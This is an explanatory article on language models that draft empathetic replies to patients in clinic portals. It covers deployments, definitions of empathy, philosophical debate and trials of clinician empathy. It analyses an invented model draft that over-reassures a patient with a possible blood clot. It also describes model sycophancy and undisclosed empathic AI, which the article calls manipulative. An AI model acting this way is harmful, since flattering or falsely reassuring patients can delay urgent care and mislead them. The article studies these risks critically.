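# Risks of machine-written empathy in messages from clinicians to patients

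## Machine-drafted messages to patients and what counts as empathy

A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients read their test results and write to their doctors and nurses. Since 2023, many hospitals and clinics have connected their portals to a large language model, a program that generates text from written instructions. The model drafts a reply to the patient's message, which a clinician then sends, edits or discards. The drafts tend to be long and kind, and people who compare them with clinicians' own messages often rate the drafts as more empathetic. A kinder reply may keep a frightened patient in touch with the clinic, but it may also falsely reassure someone who urgently needs a scan.

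### Why clinics wanted help with the inbox

Portal messaging began to grow rapidly in the United States around 2010, when federal incentives for electronic records encouraged it, and the pandemic increased it sharply. Long, McAdams-DeMarco and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Patient Portal Messages, Office Visits, and Telephone Encounters*, tracked it through the records of 140 million patients. According to the summary in JUCM, an urgent-care journal, the average patient wrote 0.99 messages a year in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, a rise of 153%. Phone calls fell by only 6% and office visits rose by 17%, so the messages added to the existing work. Dorry Segev, one of the investigators, said in NYU Langone Health's announcement that clinicians will increasingly have to fit a digital workload on top of the clinical one.

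Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, cite estimates of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes of inbox time a day per clinician, with 37% of it outside working hours. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, list remedies that health systems tried before language models: dedicated administrative teams, software that sorts messages by urgency, and fees. Medicare's administrators let clinicians bill for a reply that involves a medical decision and takes more than five minutes over seven days, but few physicians did so and message volume fell only modestly, as Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

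In April 2023, Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, announced a pilot in which a model would draft clinicians' replies to patients. The practice has since spread to many health systems, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*, a statement from the American Society of Nephrology. The aim was to reduce workload, and empathy was something of a by-product. When Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found no overall time saving at their Dutch hospital, they suggested that clinicians might still value the drafts for other reasons, such as better tone and empathy, though they had not measured either.

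### One message, from patient to reply

The morning after a ten-hour flight, a patient might write, "My left calf has been sore since I landed. Is this something to worry about?" The cause may well be a strained muscle, but it could also be a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg. Long hours of sitting make such a clot more likely, and it can kill if a piece breaks off and reaches the lungs.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the next step at Stanford, where a small, cheap model classifies the message as general, results, medications or paperwork. The calf message would presumably count as general. If the patient had attached a photo of the leg, written in Spanish or had a relative send the message as a proxy, the Stanford system would have produced no draft, because the pilot excluded such messages.

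Each category has its own prompt, a set of instructions sent to a stronger model with the patient's message and some data from the chart. The Stanford pilot used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The amount of chart data sent varies considerably. Stanford included the last clinic note, but Ohio State did not. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail what Ohio State's model received. For a general message, it received the patient's preferred name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments. Medication lists and the last three months of test results were included only with clerical messages. The hospital set these limits because of privacy, the price of each extra piece of text, and time limits on the model.

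Those limits matter a lot for the calf message. A previous clot, a recent operation or a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen would each make the pain more likely to be dangerous. A model given Ohio State's general prompt would have none of this information unless the patient mentioned it. The clinician can check the chart, but a fluent draft doesn't show what was missing from the prompt.

The prompt also sets the tone, and each institution can write its own, so some of the warmth that readers attribute to the model comes from instructions that informatics staff wrote. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists five candidate prompts from UW Health in Wisconsin. All five asked for a positive or optimistic tone, and three described the model as a "supportive" primary care provider. UW Health could run only one system-level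 prompt at a time, although its pilot included dermatology, oncology, psychiatry and family medicine. The Dutch hospital likewise used the same set of prompts for all 14 of its specialties. An instruction to stay positive therefore affects messages to a patient with a possible clot as well as to one with a mild rash.

Finally, the draft appears on the clinician's screen beside the patient's message. Stanford's version had two buttons, one to start with the draft and one to start a blank reply. The Dutch system had no option to send a draft directly, so the clinician had to review the text first. BJC HealthCare and Washington University in St. Louis, whose clinicians receive more than 5 million messages a year, have the same rule. "There is no automation without clinician approval," one of their directors told WashU IT. The rule alone does not ensure a careful reading, though, because a clinician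 can approve a draft after only a glance.

Clinicians' edits can add warmth to a draft or shorten it. In an example from Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, a draft about a stool test after norovirus stated only that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and that the patient should send the sample after that. The doctor corrected the wait to four weeks and added warmth, opening with "How annoying that you have had stomach flu" and closing with "Get well soon!" In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study at UC San Diego, the draft opened with a line about being glad that the patient's knee had improved and ran to 103 words, while the reply the physician sent had 59.

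### Drafting, rewriting and replying without review

A model that drafts for review proposes both what to tell the patient and how to phrase it. When a model only rewrites, the clinician decides on the answer and writes it, perhaps in a few blunt words, and the model rephrases it. The trade publication TechTarget describes this use, in which the software rewrites a provider's response in more empathetic and plainer language. If the clinician's note to the calf patient reads "come in today", the clinician has already made the medical judgement, but the model can still change the wording to "you may wish to consider a visit".

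Some systems now reply to patients with no clinician in between. Epic's chatbot Ask Emmie, new in 2026, uses the patient's chart to answer health questions and can put the patient in the queue for a video visit. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* reports that the care team cannot see the transcripts. According to HealthTech (2026), the care team at Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut can see patients' conversations with its PatientGPT, and a second AI agent checks the quality of the conversations and whether they reached the right person. Hartford plans to have invited more than a million adults to try it by the end of 2026.

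Evidence about one of these arrangements does not apply equally well to the others. A study of unedited model text is most relevant to the chatbots, and it may overstate both the warmth and the errors in messages that a nurse has reviewed.

Some tools now do more than draft clinicians' replies. Oracle's competing product suggests a priority for each incoming message, High or Urgent, before it drafts anything, according to Oracle (2026). It is therefore partly assessing how urgent the patient's problem is. At Vanderbilt Health, an assistant introduced in April 2026 asks patients a few follow-up questions and drafts *their* message for them. For the patient with the sore calf, that might be the most useful step, if one of the questions is whether the leg is swollen.

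### What empathy consists of

Medical researchers have never agreed on one definition of empathy, but their definitions overlap heavily. Mercer and Reynolds, whose definition appears in *Effects of Empathic Paraphrasing*, divide clinical empathy into three parts: understanding the patient's situation, perspective and feelings; communicating that understanding and checking that it is right; and acting on it with the patient in a helpful way.

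Researchers disagree about whether the clinician must also feel something. *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, a study of a widely used questionnaire, defines empathy in patient care as mainly understanding and classes emotional reaction as sympathy. *Learning Language, Un/Learning Empathy in Medical School* objects that such definitions reduce empathy to a skill that students can perform and examiners can measure. Patients seem to want feeling included. In *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy*, both patients and practitioners named emotional engagement as one of five things an empathic practitioner shows. *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)* (Bennett-Weston, Maltby and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of definitions that also found feeling among the common components.

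That gives four parts to look for: understanding, feeling, expression and helpful action. A draft reply is strongest on expression. It can reflect the patient's situation only as well as the message and the chart data in the prompt describe it, and someone else has to take the helpful action, such as booking an ultrasound. It also tends to skip a step that Mercer and Reynolds thought essential, checking with the patient that the understanding is correct, because a single message that names the patient's fear is written before the patient can confirm the guess.

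Three further terms keep apart things that the bare word "empathy" runs together.

- **Felt empathy** is empathy in which the person expressing concern has the concern. A doctor who reads the calf message with alarm and types "come in today" may feel a great deal and show almost none of it.
- **Performed empathy** is the words and behaviour, whether or not any feeling lies behind them. A model's "I'm so sorry to hear that" is performed empathy. If a clinician reads the sentence, means it and sends it, the same words may carry felt empathy too.
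- **Perceived empathy** is how empathetic a reader judges the message to be.

Nearly every claim that machine text "is more empathetic" concerns perceived empathy, and it matters whose perception is measured. Bennett-Weston and colleagues point out that the standard questionnaires capture different things. The Jefferson scale, which physicians fill in about themselves, emphasizes understanding. Patients fill in the CARE measure, which covers how the practitioner related to them, for instance how well he or she listened. Scales for outside observers focus on emotion. Practitioners' ratings of themselves can also differ from their patients' ratings of them. Studies of draft replies often use proxy raters, who score messages written for someone else and don't have that patient's symptoms.

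### Two answers about the calf

Below are two invented replies to the invented patient. The labels simplify a scheme that Lee and colleagues used to grade real drafts. That scheme had separate scores for rapport and response to emotion, but here both count as empathy.

| Reply | Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | This could be a blood clot, and I can't rule that out by message. | Informs |
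| Clinician | Please call the front desk now and come in today for an ultrasound. | Directs action |
| Clinician | If you get chest pain or trouble breathing, call 911. | Directs action |
| Clinician | I know that isn't what you hoped to hear. | Expresses empathy |
| Draft | Thank you so much for reaching out, and I'm sorry to hear that your calf has been sore since your flight. | Expresses empathy |
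| Draft | It is completely understandable to feel uneasy about a new pain, especially after a tiring journey. | Expresses empathy |
| Draft | Calf soreness after a long flight is common and often comes from sitting in one position for many hours. | Informs |
| Draft | Less often, it can be a sign of a blood clot. | Informs |
| Draft | Gentle stretching, plenty of water and rest may help over the next few days. | Directs action |
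| Draft | If you notice swelling, warmth or redness, please contact the office to schedule a visit. | Directs action |
| Draft | You know your body best, and you did the right thing by writing to us. | Expresses empathy |
| Draft | We are here for you every step of the way. | Expresses empathy |

The draft has 121 words to the clinician's 46, and half of its sentences express empathy. Readers would probably judge it the kinder message. Its facts are correct, and it mentions the clot, but it makes the visit conditional on further symptoms. A clot can hurt before the leg looks any different.

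The draft could have been warm without making that mistake. Adding "I'm sorry, this must be worrying" before the clinician's four sentences would make that reply both kind and safe. The mistake is also not known to be typical, and one complaint that Hu and colleagues collected from physicians is that drafts push patients toward visits too readily. Because the two replies differ in length, warmth and medical advice, researchers cannot tell from a reader's preference which difference the reader was responding to.

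The example also helps explain four terms. Over-reassurance is comfort that makes a patient less worried than the facts warrant, or less likely to seek needed care. A patient who stops reading at "common" has been over-reassured. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or validate a person even when this makes its response less accurate. If the patient had written "I'm sure it's just a cramp", the model might have drafted a reply that agreed. Disclosure means telling the patient that AI wrote or helped to write the message. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through relying on a tool to do the task. For example, a doctor who accepts drafts for years could become less able to break worrying news in writing.

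A message can be rated highly for empathy and still have any of these problems. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that higher empathy ratings sometimes went along with lower agreement with the scientific consensus and more potential for harm. The cleanest evidence that warmer text improves care would come from comparing real patients who received the same facts and the same instruction in warmer or cooler words. Researchers would need to measure how many patients with a clot came in that day, how many with a strained muscle were spared needless fear, and whether either group was more willing to write the next time something hurt.

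## Does empathy have to be felt? Arguments and research on clinicians who perform it

Comparing warmer and cooler wordings treats empathy as a property of the text. Some philosophers and psychologists object that the words matter because of the feeling or effort behind them, which a machine doesn't have. Others reply that a frightened patient needs to feel understood, and that how the words came about matters much less. Doctors and nurses have faced a version of this question for decades, because they often have to show concern they don't feel at that moment.

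Both sides largely agree that a machine can manage cognitive empathy, which is understanding what a person feels. They disagree mostly about emotional empathy, which is sharing the feeling to some degree, and motivational empathy, which is caring about the person's welfare and being ready to help.

### Attention in real time

Jodi Halpern of the University of California, Berkeley, describes clinical empathy as imagining what a particular moment feels like to a patient. The doctor's own emotional response to the patient, which Halpern calls resonance, guides the imagining. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) builds on this account to argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both".

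1. Empathy improves medical care because patients give fuller histories, follow treatment more often and cope better with bad news.
2. These benefits depend on the patient sensing that the clinician is following their emotions in real time.
3. An AI system cannot attend to a person in that way, because it has no emotional resonance and no intention to help.
4. So an AI system cannot supply the empathy that improves care.

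They illustrate the first premise with an example from history-taking. A patient is exhausted and depressed. She may have become depressed when exhaustion left her unable to work, or she may have felt exhausted each morning when she thought about her life. A doctor needs to know which. The studies they cite found that patients often begin with a hint, such as an anxious remark about a recurring headache. These patients tell the rest only if the doctor seems to grasp that it matters.

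The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Montemayor and his co-authors themselves weaken. Late in the paper they concede that "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states", meaning no particular inner feeling. The patient has to sense attention that follows her shifts of mood. The final argument therefore requires attention more than feeling. It also ties the benefits to what the patient senses, so a convincing imitation might produce them too.

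They have two answers. One is that an imitation could only help by accident, because the system has no aim of helping. This isn't very convincing. A smoke alarm has no intention of helping anyone, but it isn't luck when it wakes the household, because engineers designed and tested it to do that. (They also describe AI as applying rules and representations to cases, which fits current language models poorly, though they meant the objection to hold for any design.)

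Their other answer is moral. They call imitated empathy manipulative because it sets off social responses in the patient when there is nobody at the other end to warrant them. They make an exception for competent adults who know they are using a machine and treat it as a sort of smart journal, but even then they would call it "AI feedback on emotions" rather than empathy. They fear that if health systems under financial pressure can call such programs empathetic, patients will come to expect less empathy from people.

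The benefits they cite come from conversations, in which a doctor can respond to a gesture or a change of voice. *Empathy Is a Protective Factor of Burnout in Physicians* likewise reports that patients revealed more clinical detail when physicians answered their non-verbal cues non-verbally. Those cues are missing when a patient writes about her sore calf at seven and gets a reply at eleven, whoever wrote the reply. If attunement in real time is essential, a message the doctor typed unaided lacks it too. It seems more plausible that a slower kind of attention can provide some of the same benefits. Even with a machine-written draft on the screen, a clinician can still read the message carefully, notice that the patient is worried about her flight, and ask about swelling.

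### Empathy as a chosen cost

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, emphasizes effort. In a 2023 article in Nature Human Behaviour, she argued that AI empathy fails to show that "the recipient holds any unique importance". Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) quote and dispute this line in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, including Perry, give the full argument in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024), which focuses on psychotherapy.

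1. Empathy costs a person time, thought and emotional effort. These are scarce, so people choose whom to spend them on.
2. Sincere empathy is therefore a sign that someone chose to spend them on you.
3. Much of its value to the recipient lies in that sign.
4. A model's reply costs almost nothing, and the model would respond as warmly to anyone.
5. So a model's empathy cannot be such a sign, however well the model words it.

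In a talk covered in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), Perry said that AI can appraise emotions and suggest what a person might be feeling, but cannot help someone who needs another person to share the experience. More recently, *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that genuine empathy changes what people expect of a relationship, including how close it will be and whether the other person will be there later. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

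Unlike the argument from attention, this one applies even to a doctor who reads every word of a message before sending it. *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (British Friends of the Hebrew University, 2025) reports that people value a human's reply less once they suspect that AI helped to write or edit it. A patient could suspect this of a careful doctor too.

Tagesson and Stenseke, philosophers at Lund University, object that a child benefits from a parent's empathy whether or not the child thinks it genuine, so the recipient's attitude cannot determine what empathy is worth. They also cite a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that the person hugged would think less of the hug. They add that a future system tuned to one person could treat that person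 as more important than anyone else.

The hug example doesn't really answer Perry's argument, because the huggers still gave their own time to a particular person, whatever they believed about the supply of empathy. The example of the child is better because it shows that some of the good in empathy doesn't depend on what the recipient believes. This is common in medicine. A doctor who worries about a patient overnight and orders another test in the morning has helped, even if the patient never learns why.

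Perry's premises also fit friendship better than a clinic. A friend's sympathy shows that you matter to that friend. A doctor owes attention to every patient on the list, and a nurse's kindness still has value when she shows it equally to thirty people in a day. The version of the argument about prediction suits medicine better. The patient with the sore calf can reasonably want to know whether anyone will act if the leg swells tonight. A model can easily write "We are here for you every step of the way", but whether that is true depends on who is on call.

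### What the recipient gets

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, presents an argument that starts from the person receiving empathy. The four of them agree on this argument, though they had disagreed in the past about whether empathy is even a good thing. They decline to argue about whether a machine can have it.

1. Expressions of empathy do good by leaving people feeling heard, understood and cared for.
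2. Expressions of empathy from AI can leave people feeling that way.
3. A model does not tire, avoid strangers or favour its own group, as people tend to.
4. So AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare.

For the second premise, Inzlicht and colleagues point out that people often disclose more to virtual agents because they worry less about being judged, and that people feel as good after disclosing something to a chatbot as after telling a person. The evidence for the third premise is thinner and comes from their own conversations with ChatGPT, using prompts based on classic psychology experiments. They also acknowledge that the studies showing AI's superior warmth used third parties as raters, and they call for research that asks the recipients.

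Their view is worth taking seriously partly because human feeling is not a very good guide either. In *Your pain is not mine*, Stefanello (2021) argues that doctors who rely on emotional resonance will resonate more with patients who resemble them. She cites a brain-imaging study in which white and Chinese participants responded less to pain in faces of another race. Sharing the feelings of people in pain all day can also wear a doctor out. Deliberately taking the other person's perspective may not fix the problem. In nine experiments she cites, people told to take a partner's perspective were no better at predicting the partner's preferences and opinions.

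Medicine has not usually required its staff to feel empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a protocol for a review, points out that ruling out AI because it cannot feel therefore holds it to a stricter standard than medicine has usually applied to staff.

The argument's first premise is weak, at least for patients, because a patient can feel understood when nobody has understood the problem. This may not matter much among friends, but in a clinic, a patient who feels understood may stop explaining. If a kind message about travel and tiredness reassures the calf patient, and she therefore never mentions last month's operation, the message has done harm. The argument must also assume that people who feel understood usually have been. Feeling understood is at least some evidence of this in a conversation with an attentive doctor, but it is weaker evidence when a model produces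 validating sentences in response to almost any message.

Inzlicht and colleagues raise a related concern that unconditional empathy could validate selfish or harmful behaviour. They also worry that people who leave empathy to machines will become worse at it, just as drivers who rely on GPS may lose their sense of direction. Although they praise empathic AI, they call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy it without transparency.

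Whether empathy has to be felt may depend on the message. In a book chapter, Wenger, Cameron and Orlandi reject the idea that either human or machine empathy is essentially superior and weigh what each can offer in a given situation. Schaich Borg and Read argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that different applications need different sets of empathic abilities. A patient who has just opened a biopsy result may want a person to be upset on her behalf, while one who asks for a refill needs a correct answer and perhaps a pleasant one.

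### Emotional labour and two ways of acting

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term "emotional labour" for what workers do when their job requires them to show certain feelings. *Self-worth, emotional labor, work engagement, and anxiety among nurses* quotes her definition, "the management of feelings to create a publicly observable facial and bodily display". After her book *The Managed Heart* (1983), management researchers studied emotional labour in workers such as flight attendants and bill collectors.

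Eric Larson, a physician, and Xin Yao, then a doctoral student in business, applied the idea of emotional labor to doctors in *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship* (2005), published in JAMA. They distinguished two techniques. In surface acting, a doctor shows concern that she doesn't feel. In deep acting, she tries to bring about the feeling itself before and during the visit, much as a method actor would. Suppose a patient comes in for the third time, convinced that a cramp is a blood clot. A surface actor would make herself sound patient, while a deep actor might make herself feel concerned by remembering how she once waited for a relative's scan result.

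Larson and Yao preferred deep acting, which they held makes doctors better healers and more satisfied with their work. But they accepted surface acting when a doctor cannot reach real understanding in time. This might happen when the doctor's values are entirely different from the patient's, according to the University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005).

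Larson and Yao proposed this but did not test it. Research on burnout in other caring jobs fits their proposal fairly well. *Emotional labor and burnout among nurses in Iran* cites a South Korean study in which surface acting was linked to burnout, by way of stress, but deep acting was not. Among nurses who teach at universities, *Investigating the relationship between emotional labor levels, job satisfaction, and burnout* found that surface acting was linked to more burnout on every scale. Deep acting was not linked to burnout, and nurses who expressed what they really felt had less of it. *Stress Reactivity Influences the Relationship between Emotional Labor Strategies and Job Burnouts* linked deep acting to less exhaustion in Chinese hospital nurses, but only in those with high levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

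Whether surface acting causes burnout is less clear. *Emotional Labor and Burnout among Teachers*, a systematic review, found the same consistent link between the two, with mixed results for deep acting. In one study it covers, teachers began surface acting when they were already starting to feel exhausted. Part of the link may therefore exist because burnout leads to surface acting.

There is much less evidence about what patients notice. *The influence of personal and environmental factors on professionalism in medical education*, summarizing Larson and Yao's model, suggests only that surface acting "may improve patient perceptions" and that deep acting may allow a more substantial connection. Trials in which clinicians follow a script for warmth test this more directly.

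Clinicians' ratings of their own empathy can't replace patients' ratings. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) cites research in which laypeople were more likely to define clinical empathy by the quality of the relationship, while physicians focused relatively more on their own emotional experience. A doctor might feel a great deal for a patient and rate her own empathy highly, but get a low rating from the patient, who mostly saw her typing. A poor match between the two ratings suggests that patients don't reliably notice what a clinician feels. It doesn't show that feeling is useless, partly because the Jefferson scale mostly measures understanding rather than feeling.

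Clinicians disagree about performing empathy. *Clinician views on optimism and empathy in primary care consultations*, an interview study, concludes that "enacting" empathy without emotional investment is necessary self-protection, and that clinicians should not feel guilty about it. *Being kind in unkind spaces* describes studies in which medical students disliked blanket empathetic statements and simulated encounters. It also cites scholars who think acting empathetically eventually leads to real empathy, and others who think such training mostly teaches students to perform.

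*Emotional labor and burnout among nurses in Iran* gives two reasons why surface acting might wear people out: faking lowers their sense of their own worth, and suppressing their real feelings takes energy. A machine-written draft could save a doctor the energy of finding kind words for the fortieth patient of the day, but she would still be signing a sentence she doesn't mean. Whether warm drafts ease burnout or add to it may depend on whether the effort or the faking wears clinicians out more.

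Deep acting is different because the doctor sees the finished sentence before she has imagined anything. The draft helps her with deep acting if she reads "this must be worrying" and pictures the worry, but if she just clicks, she hasn't done even surface acting.

### Signing words that someone else wrote

A clinician who signs warm words written by a model might do wrong by not feeling the concern they express, by not having paid attention to the patient, or by giving the patient the false impression that she did.

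Lack of feeling seems the least serious of these risks. People write "sorry for the delay" without feeling sorry, and few patients would want a doctor to leave out a kind sentence because she was too tired to feel it. *The compassion illusion* objects that machines reproduce the language of concern without "moral participation" or accountability. This objection is stronger against a chatbot than against a draft, because the clinician who sends the draft is accountable for it.

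Lack of attention is worse than unfelt empathy. A curt reply from a doctor who misread the message is just as dangerous as a warm one. Stefanello makes a similar point about what she calls "fake empathy", the standard phrases doctors use to imitate understanding. Doctors learn nothing about the patient by using them, and can lose the patient's trust if the patient notices.

In HealthDay's *And the Oscar Goes to . . . Doc Brown?*, Larson describes the most popular obstetrician in his hometown, who sat down to light a cigarette every time he met a patient. His patients all believed that he had spent a lot of time with them, though he hadn't. Larson meant this as an example of a manner that communicates caring, and the false impression may have done no harm. It becomes harmful when a patient relies on it. If the calf patient believes that her doctor has considered the flight, her age and her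 medicines, she has a good reason to stop worrying. If the doctor only glanced at the draft, she may stay at home because of an assessment that never happened. Warm and specific prose is no longer decent evidence that somebody spent time on a message.

People often sign words that someone else wrote, and this seldom bothers anyone. The recipient of a condolence card knows that a stranger wrote the verse, but values that a friend chose the card, signed it and remembered to post it. Nobody takes the verse as proof of long thought or makes a medical decision because of it.

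A clinic's template is similar, as long as it looks like a template. Its main fault is that it may not fit. *Relationally competent attitudes and actions*, a review of research on general practice, warns that a ready-made response can be adequate in theory and still fail in the actual consultation. A model's draft usually fits better because it uses details from the patient's message, such as the flight and the calf. Those details also make it more likely to mislead than a template, which most people can recognize as a form letter.

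The closest comparison to a machine-written reply is one that a nurse writes on a doctor's behalf. The nurse has read the message and may know the patient, so somebody has paid attention. If the reply carries only the doctor's name, the patient will be wrong about who paid attention. That matters if she is relying on the doctor's judgement, but the clinic can correct this by adding the nurse's name. When a clinician approves a machine's draft at a glance, the clinic can't correct the mistake by adding a name, because nobody else has read the message.

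*Why care resists coding* distinguishes three kinds of AI use in care. In AI-assisted care, clinicians remain answerable for interpretation and communication. In AI-mediated care, software structures or filters the contact between clinician and patient. In AI-substitutive care, AI replaces part of the work with patients. The paper's ethical objections are mainly to substitution, and it treats assistance as potentially acceptable. A drafting tool is hard to place in these categories because much depends on what the clinician does before sending the message. A doctor who opens the chart, sees a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of a clot, and changes "schedule a visit" to "come in today" has given the patient her attention, even if she leaves the model's kind opening unchanged.

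### What each view would lead one to expect

The arguments are partly ethical, and no experiment will settle whether imitated concern is disrespectful. But they do lead to different expectations about patients.

| View | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matters (Montemayor and colleagues) | Patients disclose more, follow advice more often and cope better when a clinician is really attending to them. Warm text alone adds little. | Unreviewed machine messages bring the same benefits as messages from attentive clinicians. |
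| Chosen cost matters (Perry) | The same words lose value when readers believe that they took little human effort, even if a clinician signed them. | Patients who know that a machine drafted the message value it just as much. |
| The recipient's experience matters (Inzlicht and colleagues) | Patients who feel understood do better, whoever or whatever wrote the words. | Messages make patients feel understood but leave them no better off. |

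When outsiders score unlabelled messages, they don't know how much effort went into each one, and their scores don't show what a patient would have done next. High scores for machine text in such studies are therefore compatible with every row of the table. If ratings fall once readers learn that a machine wrote the message, that supports Perry. It is weaker evidence against Inzlicht and colleagues than it might seem, because they left open whether people will reject empathic AI or grow to accept it.

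## Trials and cohort studies of empathy from human clinicians

The evidence that empathy improves health comes almost entirely from human clinicians talking to patients, but it is also used to argue for warmer messages. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) opens with research that links empathic care to less pain and distress. The chatbot studies it reviews compared pieces of text and relied on proxy raters to score them. Whether the evidence from clinicians supports warmer messages depends on how much empathy helps in the consulting room and why it helps there.

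### What pooled trials found

In a randomised trial of empathy, researchers randomly assign patients to a warmer or less warm clinician, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2014) pooled 13 such trials, with outcomes as different as blood pressure, weight loss and pain. It put these on one scale by dividing the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients vary). The pooled effect was 0.11. By the usual rule of thumb even 0.2 is small, though chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large (p = 0.02).

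Most of the 13 trials tested something broader than empathy. Six taught general communication skills, three used motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people change their habits, and only one tested empathic care specifically. In eight trials the warmer group also got extras such as leaflets or coaching, which leaves five that Kelley and colleagues consider pure tests of the relationship. They point out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years, at 0.06, is even smaller than the effect in these trials. That comparison somewhat overstates the value of empathy, because a tiny reduction in heart attacks saves lives, while an equally tiny change in a pain score may be too small for anyone to notice.

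*Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) covers 28 trials, seven of which tested more empathic consultations. These improved pain, anxiety and satisfaction by an average of 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). At that effect size, a randomly chosen patient with a more empathic clinician would be doing better than one from the comparison group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if empathy had no effect. In the pain trials, the improvement was about half a point on a ten-point scale, according to Oxford University's *A dose of empathy may support patients in pain*. A clinically relevant change would be one or two points.

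*Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* (Smith, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) went back to the seven trials to see what the clinicians had learned to do, and found a lot of variation behind the average.

| Clinicians and setting | Main outcome | Effect in favour of more empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Acupuncturists treating irritable bowel syndrome, US | Symptoms | 0.52 |
| GPs seeing adults for any reason, UK | Satisfaction | 0.35 |
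| GPs managing osteoarthritis, France | Pain | 0.19 |
| Oncologists giving bad news, Japan | Distress | 0.16 |
| Interviewers talking to nursing staff about back pain, Sweden | Pain | 0.13 |
| Anaesthetists visiting patients before surgery, France | Anxiety | 0.02 |
| Practitioners giving real or placebo acupuncture, UK | Pain | −0.16 |

The second-largest effect is on satisfaction, which isn't a health outcome. The trials most often taught clinicians to explain the treatment, which five of the seven did. Only four taught general empathic remarks, such as telling patients that the doctor believed their pain was real. Some of the benefit that reviewers credit to empathy may therefore come from patients understanding their treatment.

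### A large trial in which patients noticed nothing

In *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners*, Bishop, Becque and colleagues (2025) report a much larger trial of EMPathicO, an online course in empathy and realistic optimism that took practitioners 81 minutes on average. They randomised 53 general practices in England and Wales and followed 1,682 patients for six months. Of these, 806 had come about pain in their muscles, bones or joints.

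The course made no difference to the patients. On a ten-point scale, average pain differed by 0.06 points between patients of trained and untrained practitioners, and the confidence interval excludes an improvement of more than about 0.2 points. Patients of trained practitioners felt no better able to cope with their condition and did not find their practitioners more empathic. On the CARE measure, which runs from 10 to 50, patients in the pain group rated trained practitioners 39.2 and untrained ones 39.6.

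Practitioners who took the course became more confident that they could convey empathy, by about 0.8 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and most of that gain remained eight months later. So training can make clinicians more confident in a skill without their patients noticing any change. Bishop and colleagues still rate the course as probably good value, because it cost 42 pence per patient and the estimates of cost and quality of life were slightly in its favour, but those estimates were also compatible with no difference.

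Because perceived empathy didn't rise, the trial provides little evidence about whether more of it would have eased patients' pain, and strong evidence only about this way of trying to raise it. To explain the result, Bishop and colleagues suggest that the practitioners who volunteered may already have been good communicators, and that one ten-minute appointment may be too little to shift long-standing pain. Their interviews with patients suggested that difficulty getting appointments and referrals may also have undone the benefit of a kind consultation. If so, a prompt answer in the portal might help patients even if nobody had worked on its tone.

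Other courses have done more to change patients' perceptions. *Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a 2026 review, describes an American trial in which a short course raised patients' CARE scores by 2.2 points relative to a control group. The trial measured patients' ratings of their doctors and what the doctors had learned, but did not track the patients' health.

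### A script for warmth

The largest effect in the table comes from a trial in which practitioners performed empathy from a script. In *Components of placebo effect*, Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) set out to measure how much of the placebo effect comes from the treatment ritual and how much from the person who performs it. They recruited 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowels.

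One group stayed on a waiting list. The other two had sham acupuncture twice a week for three weeks, with needles that retract into the handle instead of piercing the skin. In the "limited" group, the first meeting lasted less than five minutes. The acupuncturist told patients that this was a scientific study with instructions not to talk with them, then placed the needles and left the room for 20 minutes.

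In the "augmented" group, the first meeting lasted 45 minutes. The acupuncturist asked about the patient's symptoms, how the illness affected their relationships and way of life, problems elsewhere in the body, and what they thought had caused the illness. The script also required the acupuncturist to be friendly, repeat the patient's words, spend 20 seconds in thoughtful silence, and express confidence in the treatment. It included an empathetic line, "I can understand how difficult IBS must be for you." The acupuncturist then used the same needles as in the comparison group.

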